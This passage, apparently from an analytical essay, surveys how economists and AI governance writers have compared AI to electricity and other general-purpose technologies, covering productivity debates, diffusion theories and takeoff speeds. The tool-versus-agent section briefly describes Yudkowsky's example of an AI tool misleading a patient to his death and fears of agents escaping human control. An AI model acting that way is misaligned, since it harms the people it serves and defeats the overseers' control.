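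Electricity also has no goals. The systems Ng described had none in any important sense either, because they took an input, gave a response and stopped. AI agents do pursue goals, and they can take a step that no one thought to rule out. Electricity kills people, but in ways an electrician can learn once and guard against. Even AI that is not an agent can influence its users, whereas a power station has no influence on what people plug in. The New York Times' *Our machine masters* (2014), a column about Kelly's article, raised the concern that a music service might end up determining what its listeners like.

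Electricity and AI can both contribute to their own improvement. Cheap power helped manufacturers build better generators, but engineers had to design them. Ng described a "virtuous circle" in AI, in which a good product attracts users, whose data improve the product. This is much weaker than recursive self-improvement because it depends on people at every step. Ng also noticed that progress often slowed once a system passed human performance, partly because people could no longer supply better examples or explain its mistakes. This slowdown applies to AI that learns from human examples, but it need not apply to AI that runs its own experiments and can check the results.

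Finally, AI runs on networks and devices that already exist. A firm can try a chatbot on the computers it has. So two of the five causes of electricity's delay, old plant and missing infrastructure, do much less to slow AI's arrival in the workplace. AI companies do still need new data centres, and a hospital with paper records has to digitise them first. The difference is a good reason to expect people to adopt AI faster than they adopted electricity, but a weaker reason to expect productivity to rise faster, because firms may still have to reorganise and train people.

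A defender of the comparison can rightly reply that an analogy needs to hold only in the respect claimed, so most of what Ng said still stands. Ng claimed that an input useful for many tasks will change many industries, and that claim doesn't depend on whether the input is uniform or has goals. Kelly's pairing of electricity with aliens makes sense for the same reason.

But listeners sometimes take a comparison further than the speaker intended. Ng told the Stanford audience that comparing neural networks to the brain was probably no longer useful, because it led people to think that engineers were building artificial brains. Judged by what it leads people to think, the electricity comparison works well for someone deciding whether AI matters to a hospital or a shipping company. It works badly for someone deciding whether an AI agent will stay under control, because electricity has no goals,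 and the comparison would help only if the same were true of the agent.

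## 2017–2024: economists classify AI as a general-purpose technology

In September 2017, eight months after Ng's talk at Stanford, the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American network of academic economists, held a conference on the economics of AI. Ng had compared AI to electricity to get businesses to act. The economists wanted to know whether AI met the definition of a general-purpose technology and, if so, how it would affect economic growth.

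When they met, software had begun to match people at labelling photographs, yet American labour productivity had grown only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, less than half the 2.8% of the decade before. Productivity growth had also slowed in 28 of 29 other developed countries. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, the published version of a paper from the conference, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) treated this contrast as a return of Solow's paradox and weighed four explanations, three of them familiar from the debate about computers.

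### False hopes or delay?

The first explanation was that the hopes were false. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and passenger jets no longer fly faster than sound. The second was that statisticians were missing the gains, since people spend hours on phone apps that cost them nothing. But earlier technologies also brought uncounted benefits, and several studies had found the unmeasured gains too small to explain the slowdown. The third was that a few firms were capturing the gains and wasting much of them by fighting over them. Two of AI's most profitable uses at the time, targeting advertisements and trading shares, partly moved money from one firm to another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought the third explanation possible but unproven.

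They favoured the fourth explanation, delay, because it allows both the optimism and the bad figures to be right. Their argument was essentially David's, with more recent examples. Computers did not reach their long-run share of business equipment, about 5%, until the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. Online shops made 0.2% of American retail sales in 1999, when people were already predicting a revolution, and took two decades to approach 10%. Within firms, the measured benefits of investing in computers peaked after about seven years.

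Brynjolfsson and colleagues also roughly estimated how much AI might add to productivity. In 2016, 3.5 million of the 122 million Americans in private employment outside farming drove vehicles for a living. If self-driving vehicles allowed 1.5 million people to do the same work, 120 million workers could produce what 122 million had produced before. Labour productivity would rise by 1.7%, or 0.17% a year over ten years, from this one use. They expected much more from AI as a general-purpose technology, because many jobs involve some kind of prediction, and better machine vision or speech recognition makes other inventions possible.

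Their argument has a gap. They show that productivity growth in one decade is almost useless for predicting growth in the next (it explains less than 1% of the variation in labour productivity growth). They conclude that a bad decade is no reason for pessimism, but by the same figures it is no reason for optimism either. Weak productivity growth is to be expected both if the gains are still to come and if the hopes are false. One way to tell these apart is to look for the investments that firms are supposed to be making in the meantime.

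### The productivity J-curve

Those investments are hard to see in a firm's accounts. If a firm buys a server and spends a year reorganising its sales department around it, it records the server as an asset but the reorganisation mostly as wages. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models how this affects productivity statistics. The economist Larry Summers had suggested the comparison with an older J-curve, which describes how a country's trade balance changes after its exchange rate shifts.

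A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of output a year. In year 1 it moves five of them to building new processes for using AI. They organise data, rewrite procedures and train their colleagues, then return to ordinary production after three years. Each year that one worker spends on the new processes adds 0.2 units to the firm's output in every later year, and the processes never wear out.

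| Year | Workers producing | Workers building processes | Measured output | Output including the new processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 96 | 101 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 97 | 102 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 103 | 103 |

The firm employs 100 people throughout, so the fourth column also shows how its measured productivity changes. Measured productivity falls 5% in year 1 because statisticians count the five workers' hours but not what they make. Nobody is working less effectively. In year 4 measured productivity jumps by about 6%, while total output, including the new processes, rises by only 1%. Most of the jump comes from the five workers going back to making things that statisticians count.

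The firm in the example has no other capital, so its labour productivity and total factor productivity are the same. For total factor productivity in general, the error works out as follows:

error in measured growth ≈ (rise in output from hidden assets − rise in hidden investment) ÷ measured output

In year 1 that is (0 − 5) ÷ 100, or −5%. In year 4 it is (1 + 5) ÷ 97, or about +6%. The error in growth disappears once hidden investment and the stock of hidden assets stabilize. For example, American firms invest heavily in research and development, and each dollar seems to come with substantial hidden assets, but they have invested so steadily that the errors nearly cancel.

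The model does not specify how long the dip lasts, which depends on how long firms keep building new processes. It also assumes that these processes are worth what they cost. If they turn out to be useless, the fall in year 1 is a real loss and no rise follows.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock prices to estimate how much hidden investment there was. When investors value a firm at far more than its recorded assets, the difference may be hidden assets. Earlier research had linked each dollar of computer equipment to nearly $12 of market value, though with a wide margin of error. In a revised calculation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put American total factor productivity 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Most of the adjustment came from software, while the effects of AI were "small but growing".

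So there is decent evidence that firms had built many assets that statisticians missed. But the J-curve did not explain the slowdown that had prompted the research. In the 2018 draft, annual growth in total factor productivity fell by 1.23 percentage points after 2004 on the official figures, and by 1.68 points after the correction. The corrected slowdown was larger because firms had also been building unmeasured assets during the boom of the late 1990s. For AI alone to account for the slower growth in American output, firms would have needed about $107 billion of unmeasured investment in 2017, roughly three to four times their visible spending on AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought this was possible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years.

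Using stock prices is also a problem because they reflect investors' hopes as well as what firms own. If investors overrate AI, the method will count their mistake as capital. The method can distinguish delay from false hopes only if the market is roughly right.

### A method of invention

Electricity may not be the closest comparison if AI also changes how people make discoveries. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019), another paper from the 2017 conference, borrowed an idea that the economist Zvi Griliches had applied to hybrid corn in 1957. Griliches called double-cross hybridisation "the invention of a method of inventing" because breeders could use it to produce a variety of corn suited to each locality. Optical lenses, another example, were useful in spectacles but had a much larger effect once scientists put them into microscopes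 and telescopes.

A method of invention need not be a general-purpose technology. Genetically engineered mice changed how biologists did research, but the mice are of no use in fields such as aircraft design. Cockburn and colleagues put industrial robots in neither class and self-driving vehicles among possible general-purpose technologies. They thought that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, might belong in both classes. Their leading example was Atomwise, a company that used neural networks to predict which molecules might work as drugs but had not yet brought a drug to market.

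Cockburn and colleagues tested the idea on 95,840 scientific publications about AI and 13,615 American patents, which they sorted into robotics, learning systems and older systems based on logical rules. By 2015 nearly two thirds of the publications were in fields outside computer science. Between 2004–2006 and 2013–2015, papers on learning systems rose from 231 to 516 in medicine and from 258 to 600 in biology. The patents gave the idea less support, since 77% were still in computing and robotics patents outnumbered those on learning systems. The publications are good evidence that researchers in many fields had taken up machine learning, but not that they were discovering more as a result. The economists thought it was probably far too early to look for such effects.

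The distinction matters for growth because an ordinary improvement, such as a better light bulb, stops raising productivity growth once everyone has it. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, argue that general-purpose technologies and methods of invention have much longer-lasting effects. Brookings' *Generative AI at the crossroads* classifies generative AI as both but still predicts that firms will take a long time to integrate it. This seems right for many products, since a laboratory that finds a promising molecule in a week still has to test it on patients. But a method of invention can speed up complementary inventions, whose absence was one cause of electricity's delay. Some economists went further and modelled what would happen if AI automated research completely.

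Cockburn and colleagues worried that companies would keep valuable data to themselves, which would slow research elsewhere. Manuel Trajtenberg, Bresnahan's co-author, argued in *AI as the Next GPT* (2018) that general-purpose technologies produce losers as well as winners, and that the losers may be unwilling to wait for the long-run benefits. He distinguished innovations that enhance what people can do from those that replace them, and wanted governments to encourage the first kind, change what schools teach, and raise the professional standing of care work. Public opposition, which was not among the five causes of electricity's delay, could well slow AI, because people who lose their jobs to a technology can vote for restrictions on it.

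### Point solutions and redesigned systems

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, who edited the conference papers, looked for the cause of delay inside organisations. They describe AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper. In *Power and Prediction*, a slide presentation of their book of the same name, Goldfarb (2022) defines prediction as using information you have to generate information you don't have. Diagnosis and translation are both predictions in this sense.

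In an interview for IET's *The AI revolution may take longer than you think*, Goldfarb says most firms use AI for "point solutions", which replace a person with a machine for one task in an existing workflow. At best, this lets them do what they have always done, slightly better. A "system solution" changes the workflow itself. In the history of electricity, the single large motor at Taftville was a point solution, and unit drive with a new factory layout was a system solution.

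Agrawal, Goldfarb and Gans give the example of an AI that works out what each pupil should learn next. Schools group children by age and teach each year group a fixed curriculum, so a teacher can do little with the AI's advice. Changing that curriculum is the hard part, since so much else in a school depends on it.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021) turned this into a formal model in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*. In their model, an organisation that relies on predictions makes more varied decisions, which causes problems when one decision affects others. Suppose a clinic gives every patient twenty minutes, and an AI predicts that one patient needs five minutes and another needs fifty. Even if the predictions are perfect, they are worth little unless the clinic can also vary its bookings, rooms and nurses' shifts. The problem is smaller where each department can act without disturbing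 the others.

In his slides, Goldfarb cites a 2020 survey as evidence that firms were stuck with point solutions. Only 10% of firms in the survey reported benefits from their spending on AI. That fits the theory, but it would also fit AI that did not yet work well. *Power and Prediction* relies heavily on history. In a passage quoted by Diana (2023), Agrawal and his co-authors date electricity's forty-year delay from 1880 and write, "With AI, we are closer to 1880 than 1920."

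The book came out in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its argument works best for AI that only makes predictions and leaves the decisions to people. An AI that can also rewrite the clinic's schedule and notify the patients can change several connected steps at once, which makes some redesigns easier. It still can't abolish year groups in schools, because people make that decision and may have good reasons to refuse.

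### Job postings and exposed tasks

In the 2022 working paper *Could Machine Learning Be a General Purpose Technology?*, Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis tried to identify general-purpose technologies early instead of in hindsight. They used a large database of online job postings to compare about twenty emerging technologies. If many industries advertise for people skilled in a technology, it is probably spreading widely. If those advertisements are for research jobs, employers are probably improving the technology or inventing uses for it. The postings therefore gave them a rough measure of each of the three criteria.

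A cluster made up of machine learning and related data-science technologies ranked as relatively likely to be general-purpose. The result is only relative because the method compares technologies with one another and sets no threshold for being general-purpose. It also measures employer demand, which may reflect fashion. And a technology can be in demand in many industries while few employers in each one use it. In earlier work on health care, the same three economists found that only about one in 1,250 hospital job postings from 2015 to 2018 listed AI skills.

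The second test concerned language models. In *GPTs are GPTs*, a pun on the two meanings of the abbreviation, Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock (2023) asked which tasks such models could speed up. Rock was also one of the three economists behind the J-curve, and his co-authors on this paper worked with OpenAI. The four took about 19,000 tasks from an American government database of some 1,000 occupations. Human raters and, separately, GPT-4 judged a task "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time a person needed for it without lowering the quality.

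"GPTs are GPTs" (2023) estimated that about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed to language models, and about 19% in occupations with at least half. These figures give half weight to tasks that would need extra software. Workers could do about 15% of all tasks much faster with a language model alone, and between 47 and 56% with software built on top of the model. Better-paid occupations were generally more exposed.

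The jump from 15% to about half matters to the history of general-purpose technologies because it is an estimate of how much depended on complementary inventions, most of which did not exist in 2023. With electricity, such inventions took decades. For AI, the missing inventions were software, which language models can help to write, so this cause of delay may be much weaker.

Exposure does not predict job losses, because it doesn't distinguish between a tool that helps a worker and one that replaces the worker. It also doesn't measure whether a firm would save money by using AI, whether the law would allow it, or whether anyone would trust the result. Saving time may not increase output either. If a lawyer drafts a contract in half the time but the client takes a week to read it, the deal closes at about the same time as before. The raters mostly did not do the jobs they were judging, so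 the figures for particular occupations are rather unreliable. Eloundou and her co-authors explicitly avoided predicting how quickly people would adopt the technology.

### Small rather than slow: Gordon and Acemoglu

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, had long doubted that a productivity boom was coming. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, he believed that productivity growth was in long-run decline and that the computer boom of 1995 to 2004 was a one-off. Gordon argued that slow growth had become normal, not that progress would stop. He and Brynjolfsson later bet publicly on whether American productivity growth would average more than 1.8% a year through the 2020s, with Gordon betting that it would not.

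Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put a number on the doubts about AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His method starts from a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. When a set of tasks becomes cheaper, total factor productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the saving in their cost. If a tenth of the economy becomes a fifth cheaper to run, the gain is 2%. For the effect of AI over ten years, Acemoglu's sum was approximately:

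0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying four numbers. The first is the share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI, which he derived from ratings by Eloundou and her co-authors. The second is the share of those tasks that firms would find profitable to automate within ten years. The product of these two is 4.6% of tasks. The third number is the average saving in labour costs, and the fourth is labour's share of the cost of the tasks. The result is a gain in total factor productivity of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, so he lowered the estimate to 0.53%.

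The arithmetic is sound, so critics have focused on the inputs, which all date from early 2024 or before. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where firms often have to pay for custom systems. Many firms can share one language model, which should make more tasks worth automating. The 27% was the average from two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support, with models from 2023 or earlier. Doubling both numbers would raise the total to about 2.6%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) used the same framework with different readings of the evidence and got estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. Their median was 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

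Acemoglu also left out most of AI's possible effects on research because he thought large ones were unlikely within ten years. Acharya, Shao and Xu give some reason to doubt this. They find that firms that adopt AI spend more on research and development, and estimate that these firms raise total factor productivity across the economy by about 1.5% in a typical year after adoption. That is more than twice what Acemoglu expected over ten years. But firms that adopt AI may differ from other firms in ways that are hard to control for, so the estimate may include gains that AI did not cause.

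Acemoglu's estimate is therefore best read as a calculation of what the AI of about 2023 would add to the economy if firms used it to do existing tasks more cheaply. It still looks reasonable for that purpose, but it was a poor guide to what later models would do, because there was no reason to expect the share of tasks AI affected or the cost saving to stay fixed.

### Where the expectation of slow diffusion comes from

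Gordon and Acemoglu expected small effects, while Brynjolfsson and Agrawal expected large but delayed ones. Both views were consistent with the weak productivity figures of the 2010s. The case for delayed effects depended on several assumptions, and by 2024 economists had tested some of them much better than others.

| Assumption | Evidence by 2024 |
|---|---|
| Many industries can use AI | Publications, job postings and task ratings all supported it |
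| Firms must first make large hidden investments | Stock prices supported it for software and computers; the estimated effects of AI were still small |
| The main gains require redesigned organisations | Histories of electricity and computers supported it, along with a formal model |
| People will do the redesigning, about as fast as before | Untested |

The best-tested assumption, that AI is useful in many industries, has no direct bearing on how fast it spreads. A technology can be useful everywhere and still spread in a year if firms can use it without changing much else. The second and third assumptions imply delay, but most of the evidence for them came from earlier technologies.

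The last assumption largely determines how long the delay will be. In the J-curve example, five people spend three years on data, procedures and training. If AI did most of that work in three months, the firm's measured productivity would dip only briefly. In 2017, machine learning was mostly used to label, rank and predict, so economists had little reason to consider this possibility. By 2024, language models could write software and draft procedures, but the best-known estimates were still based on the assumption that people had to build organisations around AI.

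## 2018–2025: the comparison enters AI governance and national strategy

Economists mostly treated AI as something that firms buy and use. The idea of AI as a general-purpose technology caught on later among people who feared that AI might escape human control, after a long dispute about whether advanced AI would be a tool or an agent. In a study of four earlier cases of technology governance, RAND observed that people were already using answers to "what is AI like?" to justify particular ways of governing it.

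### Tool or agent?

Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He objected, among other things, that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. Google Maps, he pointed out, plans routes far better than he could, but it only displays the best one and lets him decide whether to follow it.

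Karnofsky thought that tools and agents differ in what they do after a calculation. Both use the data they have to work out which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool describes it and its likely results to the user. Programmers can usually choose between the two, so he expected that even a very advanced AI could run as a tool, with no goals and therefore no reason to mislead anyone.

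Yudkowsky (2012) argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that describing a plan to the user is hard because the program has to choose among possible descriptions, and any rule for choosing can go wrong. In an example he borrowed, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program replies that death is near and certain, and the patient despairs and dies, which ends the disease at no cost. People also can't check every plan. If a program recommends a DNA sequence that it predicts will cure cancer, biologists may be unable to work out for themselves whether it will.

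Yudkowsky added that most software acts without asking anyone. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because asking a person first would not be worthwhile. This argument has held up best. Karnofsky was right that a program can have broad abilities without being an agent, and a chatbot that answers a question and stops is an example. But companies later connected the same kind of language model to browsers and code editors and let it act, largely for the reason Yudkowsky gave.

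In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a different way to do without a central agent, in which a growing collection of AI services would eventually cover nearly every task, including developing new services. He gave the example of a translation program, which might contain more knowledge of history and chemistry than any human being has. But its job is to turn one text into another, and its makers would gain little by giving it goals about the future of the world.

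Drexler didn't expect this to be slow. He reasoned that if AI can speed up every human task, it can also speed up AI research. Separate programs would take over parts of the work, such as searching for better network designs, so no single machine would have to rewrite itself. People could supervise the finished products without slowing the basic research. He therefore accepted something close to Good's intelligence explosion but rejected Good's ultraintelligent machine.

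Drexler also thought that self-modifying agents would be harder to build than services and would offer customers little extra. That seems too confident, given how much people will pay for one system that can complete a whole job. He conceded that AI services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and that preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging in a collection of services needed more study.

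### Dafoe's three perspectives

In *AI Governance*, Allan Dafoe (2020), a political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, classified the field's rival pictures of AI. He wrote mainly for longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future. Many of them had come to the subject through what he called the superintelligence perspective. They pictured an AI agent far more capable than any human, and feared that people would lose control of it, especially if developers were racing and cut corners on safety. This perspective implies concentrating on the few groups likely to build such an agent.

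The "AI ecology" perspective replaces the single agent with many different systems, some like agents and others more like services or companies. It includes Drexler's services and Robin Hanson's *Age of Em*, in which machine workers displace humans economically although no single machine takes over. One danger in such a world is that competition rewards whoever gives up something people value, such as privacy, for better performance. Dafoe called this "value erosion".

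His third perspective treats AI as a general-purpose technology like steam or electricity, and he thought this was closest to how most economists and policy analysts saw it. Even fairly mundane AI could reduce labour's share of income, make surveillance and repression cheaper, concentrate markets in fewer companies and shift military power. It could also make nuclear war more likely. For instance, better undersea sensors and faster analysis of satellite images might let one country find another's hidden missiles, and a country that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them early.

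These harms can occur without a malicious user or a careless engineer. Dafoe called them structural risks and compared them with the effects of the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change without any one person being to blame. A safety test just before a product's release would not have prevented any of these effects.

Dafoe saw reasons for alarm in the comparison, but others found it reassuring. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, argues that AI continues a familiar pattern of technological evolution and that the evidence therefore doesn't support stringent regulation. But the combustion engine was also part of that pattern, and governments eventually regulated it, as they did electricity.

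Dafoe admitted that his broader view made it harder to set priorities. He did not regard the three perspectives as mutually exclusive, and recommended spreading effort across all of them.

### Large changes and lasting harm

Garfinkel (2018) had already raised a related problem in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at a London conference for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. He accepted that AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but argued that a technology can bring enormous change without giving the people who work on it early much influence over the distant future. His examples, according to EA Global's transcript, were electricity, steam, the wheel and steel. It is hard to say what an engineer in the 1880s could have done about electricity that would make life better today.

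The size of a harm therefore does not show that it will last. Early factories injured and impoverished many people, but later generations improved conditions. Early work on AI matters in the long run only if something could make a bad outcome permanent. Extinction would, and so might a dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to remove. Dafoe's list includes that kind of dictatorship, but several of his other risks, such as greater inequality, need a further argument to show that the damage would be permanent.

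Garfinkel (2023) wrote in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics, but very gradually and at different times in different places. On his account, electricity is a good guide to AI only while people still do most of the work. If AI eventually replaced human labour in most domains, he thought the closest comparisons would be the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming.

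### Electricity and armies

Students of war were meanwhile debating what sort of military technology AI was. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, judged it much closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a weapon. He expected that if companies kept driving AI forward, and armies could use similar algorithms, military AI might spread quickly around the world and narrow the gap between strong and weak armies. (He noted that the cost of computing might work against this.)

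In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) tested that expectation on electricity. They argued that a general-purpose technology changes armies through many small applications, and indirectly by making a country's factories more productive. Both effects are slow. An army depends on civilian industry for its engineers and equipment, so countries with strong civilian industries gain the most, and the gap between armies may widen.

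Armies and navies used electricity mostly for searchlights, telephones, radio and aiming guns, rather than for the electric weapons that popular writers of the time had expected. One American magazine predicted in 1911 that invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores from afar. Armed forces were also slow to adopt electrical technology. The United States Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority at sea. The army had trouble keeping its electricians, who earned about $40 a month in uniform and could make $100 as civilians.

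Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia to find out who benefited from electrification. The Russian military had tried hard to electrify. It trained scientists and subsidised firms, Japan sent a delegation to study its electric mines, and in 1904 it pioneered radio jamming. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts, and its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, where Germany captured 100,000 Russian soldiers, Russian forces had almost no working signal communications.

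Ding and Dafoe used submarines to check whether Russia simply lagged in everything. Submarines appeared in the same years but served few purposes and needed only a small group of specialists, and Russia came much closer to Britain in using them. Its best submarines matched foreign ones, and one class sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916–17, while British submarines sank 15 there over the war. This is a clever control, but one pair of countries can't establish a general law, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case.

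They expected AI's main military effects to come in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support, more than in autonomous weapons. They added that if AI followed electricity's timetable, these effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, but warned that some AI systems have an autonomy that electricity lacks.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, applied the same reasoning to whole economies in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would become the leading economic power by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors. This fear rested on the theory of "leading sectors", which holds that a country overtakes its rivals by monopolising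 innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries.

Ding thinks this theory is wrong about where power comes from. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a European research institute, he said that historians' work had shown him how central diffusion was. A single industry is rarely large enough to raise a country's productivity, but a general-purpose technology can do so if most industries adopt it. As a quick test for telling the two apart, he told EIG (2024), an American think tank, that advances in AI will transform electric cars but advances in electric cars are not transforming AI.

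His evidence comes mainly from three industrial revolutions.

| Industrial revolution | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| First | Britain rose because it dominated cotton textiles | Britain rose because it mechanised many industries |
| Second | Germany, strong in chemicals, should have come out ahead | The United States came out ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts |
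| Third | Japan, strong in consumer electronics, should have overtaken the United States | The United States kept its lead by spreading computers more widely |

Britain's rise fits both theories, so most of the evidence for choosing between them comes from the German and Japanese cases. Ding also compared a larger group of countries to see whether those with better training in software engineering used computers more.

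Ding's explanation centers on "skill infrastructure", the education that gives many people the engineering knowledge to apply a particular general-purpose technology. During the First Industrial Revolution, British mechanics attended evening lectures, and in the computer age students took degrees in computer science. Germany had more brilliant chemists, but the United States was better at applying basic chemical processes across many industries. By the same reasoning, thousands of competent engineers in hospitals, banks and factories matter more for AI than a few star researchers. Ding judged the United States better placed than China in skill infrastructure, despite China's rising numbers of patents and publications.

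In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), several scholars reviewed Ding's book and he replied. David Kang doubted the Japanese case because Japan had a much smaller population than the United States and avoided economic reforms it needed. Ding answered that Japan's challenge was real, since its economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, compared with about 65% for China today. This addresses Kang's point about population but not his point about reform. Japan's failure to reform and its slow use of computers may both have held it back, and it is hard to separate their effects using one country's history.

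Daniel Drezner complained that Ding's theory works only in hindsight. Ding pointed to research that tries to spot general-purpose technologies early by counting how many different kinds of patent use a technology's vocabulary. Drezner's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that if diffusion takes decades, one country may start to overtake another long before any politician has a reason to act.

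Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the objection that matters most for AI, though only as a question. They ask whether AI might be unique because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate, so that its own "self-replication" drives diffusion. If so, a country's supply of human engineers, on which Ding's mechanism depends, may matter less.

AI that speeds up AI research would also strengthen the case for leading sectors. Suppose country A has AI twice as capable as country B's but uses it well in only 20% of its economy, while B uses its own in 60%. If the benefit is capability multiplied by use, and B's capability is 1, B leads 0.6 to 0.4. If A's AI then doubles in capability over a year while B's improves by 20%, A leads 0.80 to 0.72, even though neither country has spread its AI any further. This is one reason Sarma and colleagues say that the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains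 in capability is how much AI accelerates AI research.

But the objection holds only if A can keep B from getting its AI. If B can buy or copy the better system, it gets 2.4 to A's 0.8, and diffusion decides the contest. The outcome therefore depends largely on secrecy, export controls and espionage. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish thinks a diffusion framework may miss these international questions, including the framework of Narayanan and Kapoor, who drew on Ding's book.

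### Diffusion as policy

By the summer of 2025, both China and the United States had made AI adoption an explicit aim. In August, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan sets adoption targets for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

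These targets measure the number of users, whereas Ding's theory is about what users accomplish with a technology. He and Dafoe had argued that an army with one electric dynamo has not adopted electricity in any useful sense. Likewise, a ministry that puts a chatbot on every desk might meet its target and work much as before. Victor Seow, a historian who reviewed Ding's book, asked what counts as successful uptake and by whose measure. That question is especially awkward when a government both sets a target and reports on its own progress.

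The American government's AI Action Plan, published that July, argued that slow adoption, particularly in large, established organisations, was limiting the benefits of AI more than any shortage of models. It proposed places where companies could test AI under lighter rules. It also called for stricter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips, so it tried both to spread AI at home and to protect a leading sector from China.

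Ding gives more weight to spreading the technology. He regards the training programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 American law best known for subsidising chip factories, as a long-term investment in skill infrastructure, provided the government carries them out in full. He also thinks shutting out Chinese students would be self-destructive, since they add to America's supply of AI engineers. But he recognises that such policies struggle to find support because the benefits of better training are spread thinly over the whole economy, while a subsidy for one industry has a small group of winners who will lobby for it.

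## 2016–2025: gradual arrival, explosive growth

Electricity remade factories and homes, but it did not permanently change the economy's growth rate. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, through both electrification and the computer. From 2016, a group of writers, many of them at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy or the research group Epoch AI, argued that AI might raise that rate about tenfold. Most still expected AI to arrive gradually.

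### Transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky had argued in 2012 that advanced AI could remain a tool. By 2016 he was choosing causes for Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

That leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of three ways. First, AI could become able to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. Second, it could become able to do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half the world's wages. Third, a technology built on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition.

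The definition is based on effects, so AI could count as transformative while lacking many human abilities. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might be enough. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He admitted that he based this estimate on many undocumented conversations, and that the advisers he relied on most were three young researchers who were his friends. One was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

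Karnofsky had compared AI to the industrial revolution rather than to a single technology. That revolution combined steam, textile machinery and the factory system, and growth itself sped up. Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that it meant something far larger than people usually mean by "transformative technologies". His colleague Ajeya Cotra set a numerical threshold of AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30% a year. This is easier to check than a historical comparison, but much stricter. The industrial revolution would fail the test, since world growth first passed 3% only shortly after 1900. The size of the jump is similar, however, because growth had also risen about tenfold between 1400 and 1900.

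### A "slow" takeoff

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that weaker AI systems would transform the world before powerful ones existed. He reasoned that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as big an impact, so the weaker systems would come first. Many people who worried about AI in the 2010s instead expected the world to look fairly ordinary until someone built a machine of roughly human ability, which would then improve very quickly.

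He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. At 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, faster than China grew during its boom. So for any given date at which superhuman AI arrives, large effects begin earlier in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

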